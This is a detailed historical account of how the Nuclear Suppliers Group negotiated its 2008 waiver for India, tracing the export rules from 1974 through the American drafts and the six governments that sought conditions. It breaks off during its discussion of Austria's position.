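# How the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India was negotiated

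## The export rule that shut India out and the group that could lift it

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of governments that agrees common rules for nuclear exports. On 6 September 2008, at the end of a three-day meeting in Vienna, its 45 members exempted India from the strictest of those rules, which allowed them to sell it reactors, uranium fuel and other civil nuclear goods. They acted by consensus on an American draft, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The decision is usually called the waiver, though some sources call it the exemption or the exception. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), agreed in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty, and no other country in that position has received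 a waiver.

India could not meet the NSG's rule on safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody turns civil nuclear material into bombs. Safeguards can cover a single reactor and its fuel, or all of a country's nuclear activities. The second kind is called full-scope safeguards, and the NSG has required it of most buyers since 1992. India had let inspectors into some sites, but letting them into the rest would have meant opening, and in effect giving up, the plants that supplied its weapons programme.

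### The 1974 explosion and the first guidelines

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. No safeguards applied to CIRUS, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, as Stewart explains in *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history of the NSG drawn largely from British government files. India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group critical of the waiver, treats the explosion as a breach of that promise in *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

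On 31 July 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, discussed with his planning staff bringing the main nuclear exporters together. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. An existing forum of exporters, the Zangger Committee, interpreted the export clause of the NPT, but France had not joined the treaty and would not work under it. France also told the Americans at the outset that it would accept no institution to formalise the exporters' agreements. The NSG therefore developed without an underlying treaty, and its guidelines bind members politically, not legally.

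The exporters quickly agreed on a trigger list, a list of goods whose sale requires safeguards. They found it much harder to agree on how far the safeguards should reach. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, but France refused. Before a meeting in September 1975, British officials estimated that four of the seven governments supported the idea and that two more would accept it if France did. In August, Britain had suggested a compromise under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards (described in the files as "contamination"). The Americans thought the French would dislike this almost as much as full-scope safeguards.

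The guidelines that the IAEA published in February 1978, on behalf of fifteen governments, followed the French position. Paragraph 4 of the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) requires safeguards on the goods transferred, but not on the rest of the buyer's programme. A further paragraph extends the requirement only to certain sensitive plants built with transferred technology. Czechoslovakia and Poland attached letters declaring that they would sell only to countries with full-scope safeguards, and the Soviet Union attached one promising to keep pressing for the principle. France alone had kept this stricter rule out of the common text, and it was not added for another fourteen years.

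For India this meant that a willing seller could still deliver a reactor if inspectors had access to it. Despite its letter of 1978, the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to build two reactors at Kudankulam, as Wagner reported in *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* (2000). The United States, by contrast, wrote full-scope safeguards into its export law in 1978. In 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, it stopped fuelling the two reactors that American industry had built at Tarapur, in Maharashtra.

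### The 1992 rule and the date in the treaty

After September 1977 the NSG did not meet for more than thirteen years. It resumed mainly because of Iraq, which had run a secret weapons programme despite belonging to the NPT, largely by buying industrial goods that the trigger list did not cover. By March 1991, when the members met in The Hague, France had indicated that it would accept full-scope safeguards. A British record from that October, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), lists Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands as having adopted the requirement nationally. It also records a German proposal, supported by Australia, to add the requirement to the guidelines.

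The members did so in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a member should not authorise the transfer of trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The members did not mean the word "peaceful" to exempt countries that also had a military programme. The announcement they issued the same day, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992), refers to all nuclear activities and omits the word.

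The rule has two exceptions, both of which matter for India. A member may supply goods essential to the safe operation of an existing plant if that plant is under safeguards. The rule also does not apply to agreements and contracts that existed when it was adopted.

The 27 governments in Warsaw gave up little trade with one another because, as Stewart points out, all of them belonged to the NPT once France joined that August. The rule restricted exports to the few countries outside the treaty.

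Although India had nuclear weapons, it came under a rule for non-nuclear-weapon states because it had tested too late. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had done so by then, but India did not until 1974. The treaty treats any country that missed the date as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India's further tests in May 1998 did not change its status. The NSG met that October to discuss those tests and Pakistan's, and reaffirmed its guidelines.

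Moving the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states would have required amending the treaty. Under Article VIII, any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any treaty member then on the IAEA's board, can block an amendment. The NSG's guidelines were easier to change. The NPT requires exporters to ensure that safeguards apply to what they sell, but the Zangger Committee's conditions of supply, which interpret that clause, do not require full-scope safeguards. That requirement was in the NSG's own guidelines, and the governments that had written them could suspend it for one country. Doing so would go back on a wider promise, however, because in 1995 a conference of the NPT's members had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply.

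Sources disagree about how long India's exclusion lasted because they count from different events. The 1974 test came 34 years before the waiver, hence the talk of a 34-year embargo; Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister in 2008, likewise spoke of a "decades-long isolation". The Warsaw rule came 16 years before the waiver. The longer figure is imprecise because there was no common ban until 1992. Before then, the United States and some other governments cut their own trade, while others carried on. Dawn's *Russia breaks nuclear boycott on India*, a Pakistani newspaper report, says that France, China and Russia kept supplying Tarapur with fuel after the Americans stopped. It dates the American stop only to "after 1974", while the Arms Control Association gives 1980. The shorter figure is the age of the formal rule, though some trade continued despite it.

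### How the group decides

The NSG is a rather light organisation, judging by its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005). Members meet once a year in plenary, and the chair rotates among them. Germany held it in 2008. A Consultative Group meets at least twice a year to discuss the guidelines, and Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers. Each government grants or refuses export licences under its own law, and the NSG does not rule on individual sales.

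Members have to act together only when they change the guidelines. The version in force during the India negotiation, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), requires unanimous consent for any change. A change passes if nobody objects, even if some members don't speak in favour, so each member has a veto. Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations and no reactors to sell, had the same formal power to stop the waiver as the United States. By the NSG's own account, most members lack a self-sufficient fuel industry and import much of what they need, so these two countries were less unusual in the group than its name suggests.

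The members had never agreed to ban sales of the two most sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment makes reactor fuel and reprocessing recovers plutonium from used fuel, but both can also make material for bombs. The 1978 guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling these technologies. The members could not agree on anything firmer in the 1990s, and the wording was unchanged in 2007, so a government worried about what India might buy could not rely on the guidelines alone.

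The group's meetings are closed. The public statement of September 2008 is a few sentences long and records that governments "exchanged views and addressed a series of questions" about the draft, without giving the views or the questions. For the 1970s and early 1990s, Stewart could read British diplomats' reports home, because British files open after about twenty years. On that timetable, the papers from 2008 will stay closed until about 2028. The rules are set out in official texts, but the evidence for what governments said to one another in 2008 comes from leaked American cables, memoirs by people with reputations to protect, and diplomats who spoke to reporters anonymously.

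Each member can veto changes to the group's rules, but that veto does not let it enforce them. Paragraph 16 of the guidelines covers consultation and a joint response when members suspect a buyer of breaking its undertakings. The guidelines set no penalty for a member government that makes a sale they prohibit.

In August 2000 Russia agreed to supply the Tarapur plant with low-enriched uranium and invoked the safety exception. The Tarapur reactors were under safeguards, which met half of the test, but a State Department official told Wagner that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the NSG's safety requirements. The members discussed the deal in December, and Russia shipped the fuel anyway. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (2001), the State Department's deputy spokesman, Reeker, accused Russia on 16 February 2001 of violating its commitments and called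 on it to cancel the arrangement. He added that the "overwhelming majority" of members had voiced strong concerns in December. This is one party's account of a closed meeting, but nothing in Russia's defence contradicts it. Moscow argued that the exception applied and did not claim that the other members were content with the deal.

Russia stayed in the NSG, and in March 2006 it agreed to supply Tarapur again under the same clause, as RFE/RL (2006) reported. India's foreign ministry denied any breach of the guidelines in a statement carried by the news site Rediff. At a briefing published by the Indian Embassy in Washington, a reporter asked whether the NSG would have to clear the sale, and the Indian official replied that Russia had notified the members and named the clause. He had a point on procedure, since a supplier using the exception is asked to inform the other members and consult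 them "if appropriate", but does not need their approval. Russia decided for itself whether a fuel shortage at Tarapur was really a safety problem.

Kudankulam raised the same difficulty under the exception for old contracts. Russia maintained that the 1988 deal predated the Warsaw rule and so was exempt. A US State Department official, again unnamed, replied that the deal did not qualify. According to Wagner, India and the Soviet Union had reached an understanding in 1988 but had signed no official agreement and paid no money.

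Without a waiver, India could buy some nuclear supplies from a government willing to put up with complaints, but it could not base a large power programme on one such supplier and two disputed exceptions. The United States was also badly placed to sell on similar terms, because it had accused Russia of a violation in 2001.

### The bargain of July 2005

The United States changed course on 18 July 2005, in the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005). Bush undertook to adjust American law and to work with other governments to adjust international rules so that India could have full civil nuclear trade. In return, according to a summary in Outlook India's *Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones in phases and place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. It would also sign an Additional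 Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights of information and access, and continue its voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests. Four steps had to follow. First, Congress had to allow such trade in principle, which it did in December 2006 with the Hyde Act, whose conditions included an end to trade after a test. India then had to negotiate a safeguards agreement for its civil plants, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008. Next, the NSG had to grant the waiver. Finally, Congress had to approve the two countries' detailed cooperation agreement, a step the Senate completed on 1 October 2008.

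The bargain would not have brought India into line with the 1992 rule. India's military plants were to stay closed to inspectors, and Singh assured parliament that the joint statement did not limit the weapons programme, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Nicholas Burns, the State Department official who presented the deal to reporters, said the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state. Even if India kept every promise it made in July 2005, it would therefore remain a non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards, and Washington would have to ask the other NSG members for an exception.

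## American soundings and the first draft, 2005 to August 2008

The State Department began sounding out the other members within two weeks of the joint statement. It sent its embassies talking points to deliver as a demarche, a formal statement of one government's position to another, and the embassies cabled back what they heard. Several of these cables have leaked. Each is an American diplomat's account of a conversation, usually with an official well below the rank of minister, so the cables are better evidence of what foreign ministries worried about than of what governments would finally do.

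### First reactions in the capitals

On 29 July 2005 Therese Healy, a disarmament official in Ireland's foreign ministry, asked how the United States meant to reconcile the plan with the NSG guidelines and the NPT, according to U.S. Embassy Dublin's *Ireland Seeks More Details on U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2005). She also asked how it fitted the European Union's long-standing policy of urging every country to join the treaty. She added that a special approach for India would affect efforts to deal with North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel.

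New Zealand, later one of the most outspoken critics, gave the mildest reply. Deborah Pankhurst, deputy director of its disarmament division, thought any measure putting reactors under safeguards was a good thing, according to U.S. Embassy Wellington's *New Zealand on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative* (2005). She predicted that any concern her government had would be about the effect on the NPT. She was speaking unofficially, and nobody had yet raised the matter with ministers.

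Austria had studied the plan more closely. Alexander Kmentt, who dealt with disarmament at the foreign ministry in Vienna, called its implications "a tectonic shift", according to U.S. Embassy Vienna's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2005). He said India had behaved responsibly in not spreading weapons technology. Critics would say the deal recognised India as a nuclear-weapon state in all but name, but Kmentt thought it also just acknowledged reality. He feared that Iran and North Korea would accuse the United States of a double standard and that China would seek the same status for Pakistan. He also asked whether India would ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Even if the NSG could not agree, he expected "market forces" to lead France and others to follow the Americans.

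By 25 October Kmentt and his superior, Dorothea Auer, were asking harder questions, according to U.S. Embassy Vienna's *Demarche to Austria on U.S. Proposals to Enable Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2005). They asked why Washington had negotiated in such secrecy. Kmentt pointed out that India would fulfill its commitments only after the United States and others had taken several important steps, and he asked what would stop India from taking the benefits and then breaking its promises. The American diplomat answered that both sides had negotiated seriously and that Washington expected India to keep its promises. On Pakistan, he said that India would remain an exception if the international community kept it as one. Neither answer described a mechanism for holding India to its promises or keeping it the only exception, and the argument in 2008 was largely about whether to write such mechanisms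 into the waiver.

The Swiss were most worried about Iran. Iran belonged to the NPT and was under pressure to restrain its nuclear programme, while India had stayed outside the treaty, built weapons and stood to gain access to nuclear trade. Andreas Friedrich, the head of disarmament at the Swiss foreign ministry, said on 15 March 2006 that an exception for India would weaken the international case against Iran's programme, according to U.S. Embassy Bern's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2006). He did not see how the NSG could offer an exception to only one country. The American diplomat replied that the NPT was a means of preventing proliferation, not an end in itself. The diplomat argued that India was not going to give up its weapons as South Africa had, so bringing it closer to the NSG's rules was the next best thing.

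Two days later Friedrich's political superior, Urs Ziswiler, told the American ambassador that Switzerland would not publicly oppose the deal. The embassy concluded that the specialists disliked the plan but that the politicians did not want a quarrel with Washington or New Delhi. It expected Bern to ask many questions and "eventually to go with the consensus". Switzerland joined the consensus two and a half years later.

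### Two years of discussion without a decision

U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *Initial Indian Outreach to the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2005) shows that India began lobbying members before their October 2005 meeting. At that meeting the Americans explained the July bargain but offered no text. Officials from member governments anonymously described the discussion to the Arms Control Association's magazine, Arms Control Today, for its article *Suppliers Weigh Indian Nuclear Cooperation*. France, Russia and Britain favoured the plan, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland had strong reservations, and most members were undecided. Canada asked why Washington had not obtained an Indian promise to stop making material for bombs.

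The Americans circulated a draft before the next meeting, on 22 and 23 March 2006. According to Arms Control Association sources, thirty delegations spoke about the deal, but apparently none discussed the draft's wording. The members did not agree to put the draft on the agenda of their annual plenary. At the plenary, in Brasilia in June, American, British and French officials reportedly tried to get a favourable reference to the deal into the closing statement, but other members refused. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Still Split on U.S.-Indian Deal* also reports that China said for the first time that it would prefer general criteria to an exemption for India alone. Under such criteria, Pakistan, where China had nuclear projects under way, might also have qualified.

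India did not attend the Brasilia meeting despite American urging, but its officials briefed the members in Vienna that October. Two officials from member governments said afterwards that the briefing had not settled all the critics' concerns, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Updated on U.S.-Indian Deal*.

The same month, two years before the NSG's decision, Ireland's foreign minister set out his government's position in a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas. He said the deal raised "fundamental concerns" because India was outside the NPT. He had raised these concerns on 18 October with Shyam Saran, Singh's special envoy, who argued that the deal would strengthen non-proliferation in practice. The minister did not say that Ireland would block a waiver. He said its final view would depend on the likely effect on the non-proliferation regime, what like-minded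 countries did and the balance of opinion in the NSG, which suggested that Ireland did not intend to act alone.

### Why the request waited until August 2008

Before taking a position, most members wanted to see what Congress would do, the agreement between India and the United States, and India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Congress wanted the NSG to go first. Under the Hyde Act, the president had to certify seven things, listed in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, before Congress could approve the bilateral agreement. Two were that India and the IAEA had completed every legal step short of signing a safeguards agreement, and that the NSG had "decided by consensus" to permit supply.

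The two governments settled the text of their bilateral agreement in July 2007. India and the IAEA finished drafting the safeguards agreement in March 2008, but Singh could not submit it because his coalition depended on the votes of Communist parties, which opposed closer relations with the United States. He spent months trying to win them over, while the Bush administration warned him that it might run out of time to get the deal through the NSG. In July he went ahead without the Communists, and the IAEA circulated the draft to its board on 9 July. This led to a confidence vote on 22 July, which the government won by 275 to 256 with the help of a previously hostile party. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* describes an unruly session, with allegations of bribery and six lawmakers released from jail to vote.

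The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August. U.S. Mission UNVIE's cable that evening, *IAEA/India* (2008), counted only ten states with broader reservations about the agreement. They included Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, five of the six governments that would later seek conditions in the NSG. The sixth, New Zealand, pointed to the importance of the coming NSG meeting. Ireland said it would have abstained in a vote. Switzerland warned that the agreement and an NSG exception together would mean the end of the non-proliferation regime as governments knew it. Austria stressed that its statement did not endorse a waiver. The mission expected trouble from Switzerland, Austria and Ireland in the NSG, but it reported an overwhelming sense of support for bringing India in.

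Because of the November elections, Congress expected to sit only from 8 to 26 September before ending its work for the year. In *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, Kerr (2008) explained to members of Congress on 14 August that American law required the president to consult two committees for at least thirty days of continuous session before a vote, and that the committees then had to hold hearings. Thirty days would not fit into the September sitting even if the NSG approved the waiver at its first attempt. The administration nevertheless aimed for a waiver by early September, with the bilateral agreement to follow later that month.

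It came close to keeping that timetable. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and the Senate approved it three weeks later. Congress could therefore relax the thirty-day rule. The more serious deadline was Bush's departure from office in January 2009, because neither government could count on his successor to press the other members as hard.

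The short timetable affected the other governments too. The NSG was to meet on 21 August. U.S. Embassy Bern's *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) noted that the Swiss cabinet had to decide on any NSG exception itself, and that its first regular meeting after the summer recess was on 20 August.

The order of events also created a commercial problem for the Americans. Once the NSG granted a waiver, Russian and French companies could sell to India while American companies waited for Congress. Russia had already negotiated an agreement for four more reactors. Varadarajan (2008) reported in *U.S. says NSG waiver for India will be 'clean' but not 'unconditional'* that the chief American negotiator, Richard Stratford, had objected to this sequence while Congress was writing the Hyde Act. Varadarajan, who covered the negotiation for the Indian newspaper The Hindu and had good access to Indian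 officials, wrote that Washington was thought to have a "political understanding" with Russia and France that they would not rush to sign contracts.

### The drafts of March 2006 and August 2008

The Arms Control Association obtained and released both drafts, neither of which was officially published. *NSG draft waiver for India covers all nuclear, 'dual use' items* (Varadarajan, 2008) provides some independent support for the later one. It described the draft's contents and quoted several of the same sentences the day before the association's release.

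The March 2006 draft would have allowed sales to safeguarded civil plants in India. Its main condition was that the selling government be satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments, including the test moratorium. *U.S. NSG India Proposal* (2006), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, contains the full text. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, objected there that each seller would judge India's record for itself. A government eager for a contract might well have judged generously, though it would have found it hard to declare itself satisfied the week after an Indian test.

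The draft would have exempted India, but it also said that members would keep striving for the "earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards, which would open all of India's plants to inspectors.

A bracketed phrase described India as a state "not party, and never having been a party" to the NPT. Varadarajan (2006), in *And now on to the NSG*, considered this wording clever. The 1992 rule applied to non-nuclear-weapon states, and only the NPT defined that term. If the definition did not cover a country that had never joined the treaty, the members could supply India and still say they had kept their rule. The wording also excluded North Korea, which had joined the treaty and left it, but it applied to Israel and Pakistan as well as India.

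The Americans revised this text with India in late July 2008. They removed the sentence on full-scope safeguards after India objected to it, according to domain-b's *US removes offending stipulation from exemption draft submitted to NSG* (2008), an Indian news report. They also removed the phrase about the NPT and, more importantly, the condition that the seller be satisfied with India's conduct. Both drafts noted and welcomed India's commitments, but the August draft did not make sales depend on them. The United States submitted the August draft on 6 August to Germany, which held the chair. Its text, in five numbered paragraphs, is in Kimball's *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008).

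Paragraph 1 lists the members' aims, such as limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons and achieving the "widest possible implementation" of the NPT's objectives. Varadarajan explains that India could accept a reference to a treaty it had refused to sign because it read those objectives as an end to the arms race and progress towards disarmament.

Paragraph 2 lists what India had done or promised. It restates the July 2005 bargain on separation, safeguards, the Additional Protocol and the test moratorium. It also states that India had refrained from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it, adopted a national export control system and committed itself to the NSG's guidelines, and that it was ready to work for a treaty ending the production of bomb material.

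Two changes of wording in this list favoured India. The 2006 draft referred to safeguards "in perpetuity", as the Hyde Act did, while the new one referred to safeguards in line with IAEA standards, principles and practices. The new draft also said that India had taken its steps "voluntarily". According to Varadarajan, the word was meant to dispel any impression that India's promises to the United States had become obligations to the whole group.

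Under the waiver in paragraph 3, members could sell India trigger-list goods despite the rule on full-scope safeguards, if the goods were for peaceful purposes and for use in safeguarded civil plants. Every other provision of the guidelines still applied, including paragraph 16 and the requirement that the buyer give an assurance that it would not use the goods for explosives. The waiver did not exclude enrichment or reprocessing equipment. A second clause covered dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The guidelines had never banned their sale to India, but they told members to consider whether a buyer had full-scope safeguards. The draft removed that consideration for sales to safeguarded civil plants.

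A third clause replaced the old condition and said that members would "maintain contact and consult through regular channels" on how the guidelines were working. Varadarajan thought that any member could use this clause to demand consultations if it believed India had broken its word, but that suspending the waiver would presumably need a consensus. A single opponent could block the waiver's adoption, but if he was right, any friendly supplier could later prevent its suspension, even after a nuclear test, though other members could still halt their own sales.

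Under paragraph 4, the chair was to review proposed amendments to the guidelines with all countries that followed them without belonging to the NSG, and to invite their comments. The paragraph added, for India alone, that the "participation of India in the decisions" on amendments would "facilitate their implementation by India". Kimball argued that this in effect gave India a veto. Indian officials told Varadarajan that it fell short of a member's rights but made clear that India was not answerable for rules adopted without its agreement. India also had a commercial interest in the provision, because some campaigners wanted the NSG to ban exports of pressurised heavy-water reactors, the type that India knew how to build.

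The Indian reading is closer to the text, because the paragraph would not have stopped members from adopting an amendment over India's objection. But India could then have cited this sentence to justify not following the amendment, and still kept the waiver. The wording also went further than the Americans' actual offer. They had proposed that India observe the group's discussions, which India did not want to do without a part in the decisions.

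Paragraph 5 merely asks for the statement to go to the IAEA, for circulation to its members.

### The case for a clean waiver

India wanted what its officials called a "clean and unconditional" waiver, meaning one that required nothing of India beyond Singh's promises of July 2005 and, above all, had no clause ending trade after a nuclear test. David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, accepted only the word "clean". On 23 July he told reporters that it meant an exemption not loaded with concerns already covered by the bilateral agreement, the IAEA safeguards and the president's determinations under the Hyde Act. Pressed on what conditions he had in mind, he said he had not promised any. Indian officials noticed the distinction, especially since the Americans had been telling them for months that the waiver might contain "reasonable conditionalities".

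India's main argument was that its testing moratorium was a unilateral policy. Officials said they were committed to it but could go no further. A clause ending trade after a test would have turned the moratorium into a condition of supply from 45 governments. Some of those governments had laws that required them to stop exports, but others had agreements with India that did not require this, and India saw no reason to extend the strictest rule to everyone.

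India also had a practical reason, which was its need for fuel. It had already lost its American supply at Tarapur. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had defended the safeguards agreement at home as permanent inspections in return for permanent supplies. But an IAEA source told Arms Control Today that India could not end the inspections on its own. If the suppliers cut off trade, India might have to keep accepting inspections of reactors it had no fuel to run.

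Domestic politics also left Singh little room to compromise. The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, had spent July accusing him of giving up India's freedom to test, and a termination clause would have supported that charge weeks after he survived a vote by a margin of 19. An unnamed official said that India would "reserve the right to walk away" if the NSG imposed conditions. The vote had shown that the political constraint was real, but such statements were also partly a bargaining tactic. *India Continues to Debate Nuclear Initiative, Wary of NSG Conditions* (2008), a U.S. Embassy New Delhi cable of 30 July, observed that the Indian government was using the press to send messages to the Americans.

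Kimball urged the members to reject the August draft outright. Failing that, he wanted them to end trade and require the return of unused fuel if India tested, to ban sales of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, and to wait until India had concluded a meaningful Additional Protocol. He also wanted India to stop producing bomb material and make its moratorium legally binding. India planned to build a fuel reserve large enough to outlast a cut-off, which he argued would let it test without fear of losing its supply. Imported uranium would also free India's limited domestic supply for weapons. He considered this incompatible with NPT members' duty not to assist another country's weapons programme.

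Indian officials answered several of these points, which New Zealand's disarmament minister had also raised, in *No more flexibility left in India's position* (Varadarajan 2008). They said that India had already accepted an Additional Protocol, and that the NSG did not need to add provisions on ending safeguards because the IAEA agreement had its own. They also said that India did not need foreign enrichment and reprocessing technology but should be free to buy equipment for use under safeguards. They did not answer the point about domestic uranium in the article. Varadarajan himself had defended the deal in 2006 by arguing that the NSG had allowed sales without full-scope safeguards until 1992, and that returning to that practice for India would not destroy the regime. This is a fair reply to the claim that any exemption would be ruinous, but it does not address the narrower demand for a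 consequence if India conducted a nuclear test.

Mulford's defence had the same gap. The Hyde Act and the bilateral agreement governed American exports, so they could not stop Russia or France from selling to India if it tested. Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice about this on 5 August, the day before the draft went to Germany. He reminded her of her February promise that the NSG's decision would be fully consistent with the Hyde Act. He wanted all NSG members to end nuclear trade with India at once if it tested, and he warned that Congress would not consider the bilateral agreement outside the normal legal requirements if the waiver lacked such conditions.

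Washington had therefore given India a draft without conditions while Congress was demanding them. Varadarajan reported that the administration had told Berman the NSG meeting would address his points. Indian officials suspected that the Americans would let other members propose what Washington could not propose itself, and planned to have Singh tell Bush by telephone that the draft was the "outer limit" of India's flexibility. Some NSG diplomats also doubted that the text was final. An unnamed diplomat quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008) did not think the Americans expected the group to approve it. On 22 August, while the members were meeting in Vienna, the State Department's Richard Boucher said that Washington was pushing for a clean text but that "there might be some changes that we could accept" (PTI, *US hints at changes in draft NSG waiver*, 2008).

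## The six objecting states and the first Vienna meeting, August 2008

Four of the 45 governments that received the American draft of 6 August campaigned for it, and six jointly asked for conditions. Many of the others would have preferred a stricter text, but most of what they told American diplomats that month suggests they would not insist on one.

### How the members lined up

On the eve of the meeting, Varadarajan (2008) reported in *For nuclear club, it's decision time on India* that the active supporters were the United States, Russia, France and Britain. Indian officials were talking about importing reactors with a total capacity of 40 gigawatts, roughly forty large units, and the United States, France, Russia and Japan all expected a share of the orders. Saira Bano, a researcher who later described the negotiation in The Diplomat, attributes French, Russian and British support to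 commercial interest. This explanation fits Britain least well, since Varadarajan did not list it among the countries expecting reactor business.

Britain still worked hard for the draft. On 12 August a Foreign Office official said that Britain had sent briefing papers to its posts around the world to encourage them to lobby, according to U.S. Embassy London (2008). British and American diplomats went together to the foreign ministry in Lisbon, and Portugal supported the draft, according to U.S. Embassy Lisbon's *Portugal Supports Draft Exception Text for India* (2008). In Brussels, a French diplomat joined them.

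Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan supported a waiver with less enthusiasm. Varadarajan expected "quiet backing" from Australia, Germany and Japan, though Germany and Japan had reservations about parts of the draft. Canada had changed its position the most. It had helped to found the group in response to the 1974 explosion, but in late July Stephen Harper's cabinet cleared the way for it to back the deal. This did not commit Canada to the American wording, and Arms Control Today was told that Canada supported possible amendments at the August meeting.

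The rest were mostly smaller states. American embassies reported to Washington on several of them on 12 and 13 August, and the replies show that governments could share the critics' worries without joining them. According to U.S. Embassy Brussels' *Within Domestic Political Constraints, Belgium Will Support the Nuclear Suppliers Group Draft* (2008), a Belgian official said that Belgium would not oppose the draft. He expected India to negotiate an Additional Protocol and wanted it to refrain from testing and eventually join the NPT. The six objecting states wanted much the same from India, but they wanted these conditions written into the waiver.

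Denmark's most senior foreign ministry official, Michael Zilmer-Johns, thought India still had to take further steps to show that the deal would not undermine existing rules. He nevertheless promised that Denmark "will not be a spoiler", according to U.S. Embassy Copenhagen's *Denmark on Nuclear Suppliers Group Draft Exception Text for India* (2008). But the foreign minister could not return to parliament's foreign policy committee until 4 September, so Denmark would have struggled to approve the waiver in August, however willing it was.

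In Ankara, a Turkish official asked whether the waiver would upset the balance between India and Pakistan, and whether Iran would cite it as a double standard. He personally thought Turkey would not block a consensus if one emerged, according to U.S. Embassy Ankara's *Turkey* (2008).

Neither Varadarajan's list nor Bano's includes China. Bano counts Sweden among the "like-minded" critics, as New Zealand's disarmament minister did at the time, and the Arms Control Association added Japan. But neither Sweden nor Japan joined the joint statement that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made when the meeting opened.

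### The joint position

The six sought amendments to the exemption rather than its refusal. In their opening statement, which Varadarajan (2008) obtained and published in full in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*, they recognised India's "unique need" for a secure energy supply, appreciated its recent commitments on non-proliferation, and described the NPT as the most successful arms-control instrument the world has known. They said they would propose amendments "with a view to increasing the level of comfort with the proposed exemption". They added that none of these should affect the goal of peaceful nuclear cooperation with India, and that they looked forward to working "towards an exemption".

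The six states in effect accepted, in their statement on the first morning, that India would get some kind of waiver. This cautious use of their veto made it easy for undecided governments to support individual amendments, but it gave India and the United States little reason to fear a flat refusal.

The six also said that every substantive amendment drew on UN Security Council resolutions, NSG members' domestic laws or their existing supply agreements. This was a good answer to the complaint that they were inventing obstacles for India. The Hyde Act, for example, already provided for an end to American trade after a test. But the Bush administration objected to applying such rules to the whole group. Two days before the meeting, Richard Boucher of the State Department said that some people wanted all the Hyde Act's provisions "legislated in some international fashion", according to the Arms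 Control Association's *Averting a Nonproliferation Disaster*. He added, "We don't think that is the right way."

### What each of the six wanted, and why

On 17 July, five weeks before the meeting, the political director of **Austria's** foreign ministry, Mayr-Harting, told the Americans that they should be ready to accept conditions if they wanted a faster timetable than normal, according to U.S. Embassy Vienna's *U/S Burns Discusses Indian Nuclear Deal and Iran Sanctions with Austrians* (2008). He complained of India's "take it or leave it" attitude. He also said that the NSG was not a "rubber stamp" and that its members might revisit several of the conditions Congress had put in the Hyde Act.

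Austria's election on 28 September also mattered. Austrians are strongly anti-nuclear and once voted in a referendum against switching on their first reactor. Mayr-Harting said that Austria's political situation meant the government had to show it had "added something" to the agreement that would advance non-proliferation. The next day Winkler, the state secretary at the foreign ministry, told Under Secretary of State William Burns (not the Nicholas Burns who had presented the deal in 2005) that Austria would prefer to decide after the election.

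The election explains why Austria's government wanted either a delay or a visible concession, but not its objections, most of which its diplomats had raised in 2005. The demand was easier to meet than a fixed list of conditions would have been, because the concession could be quite small.

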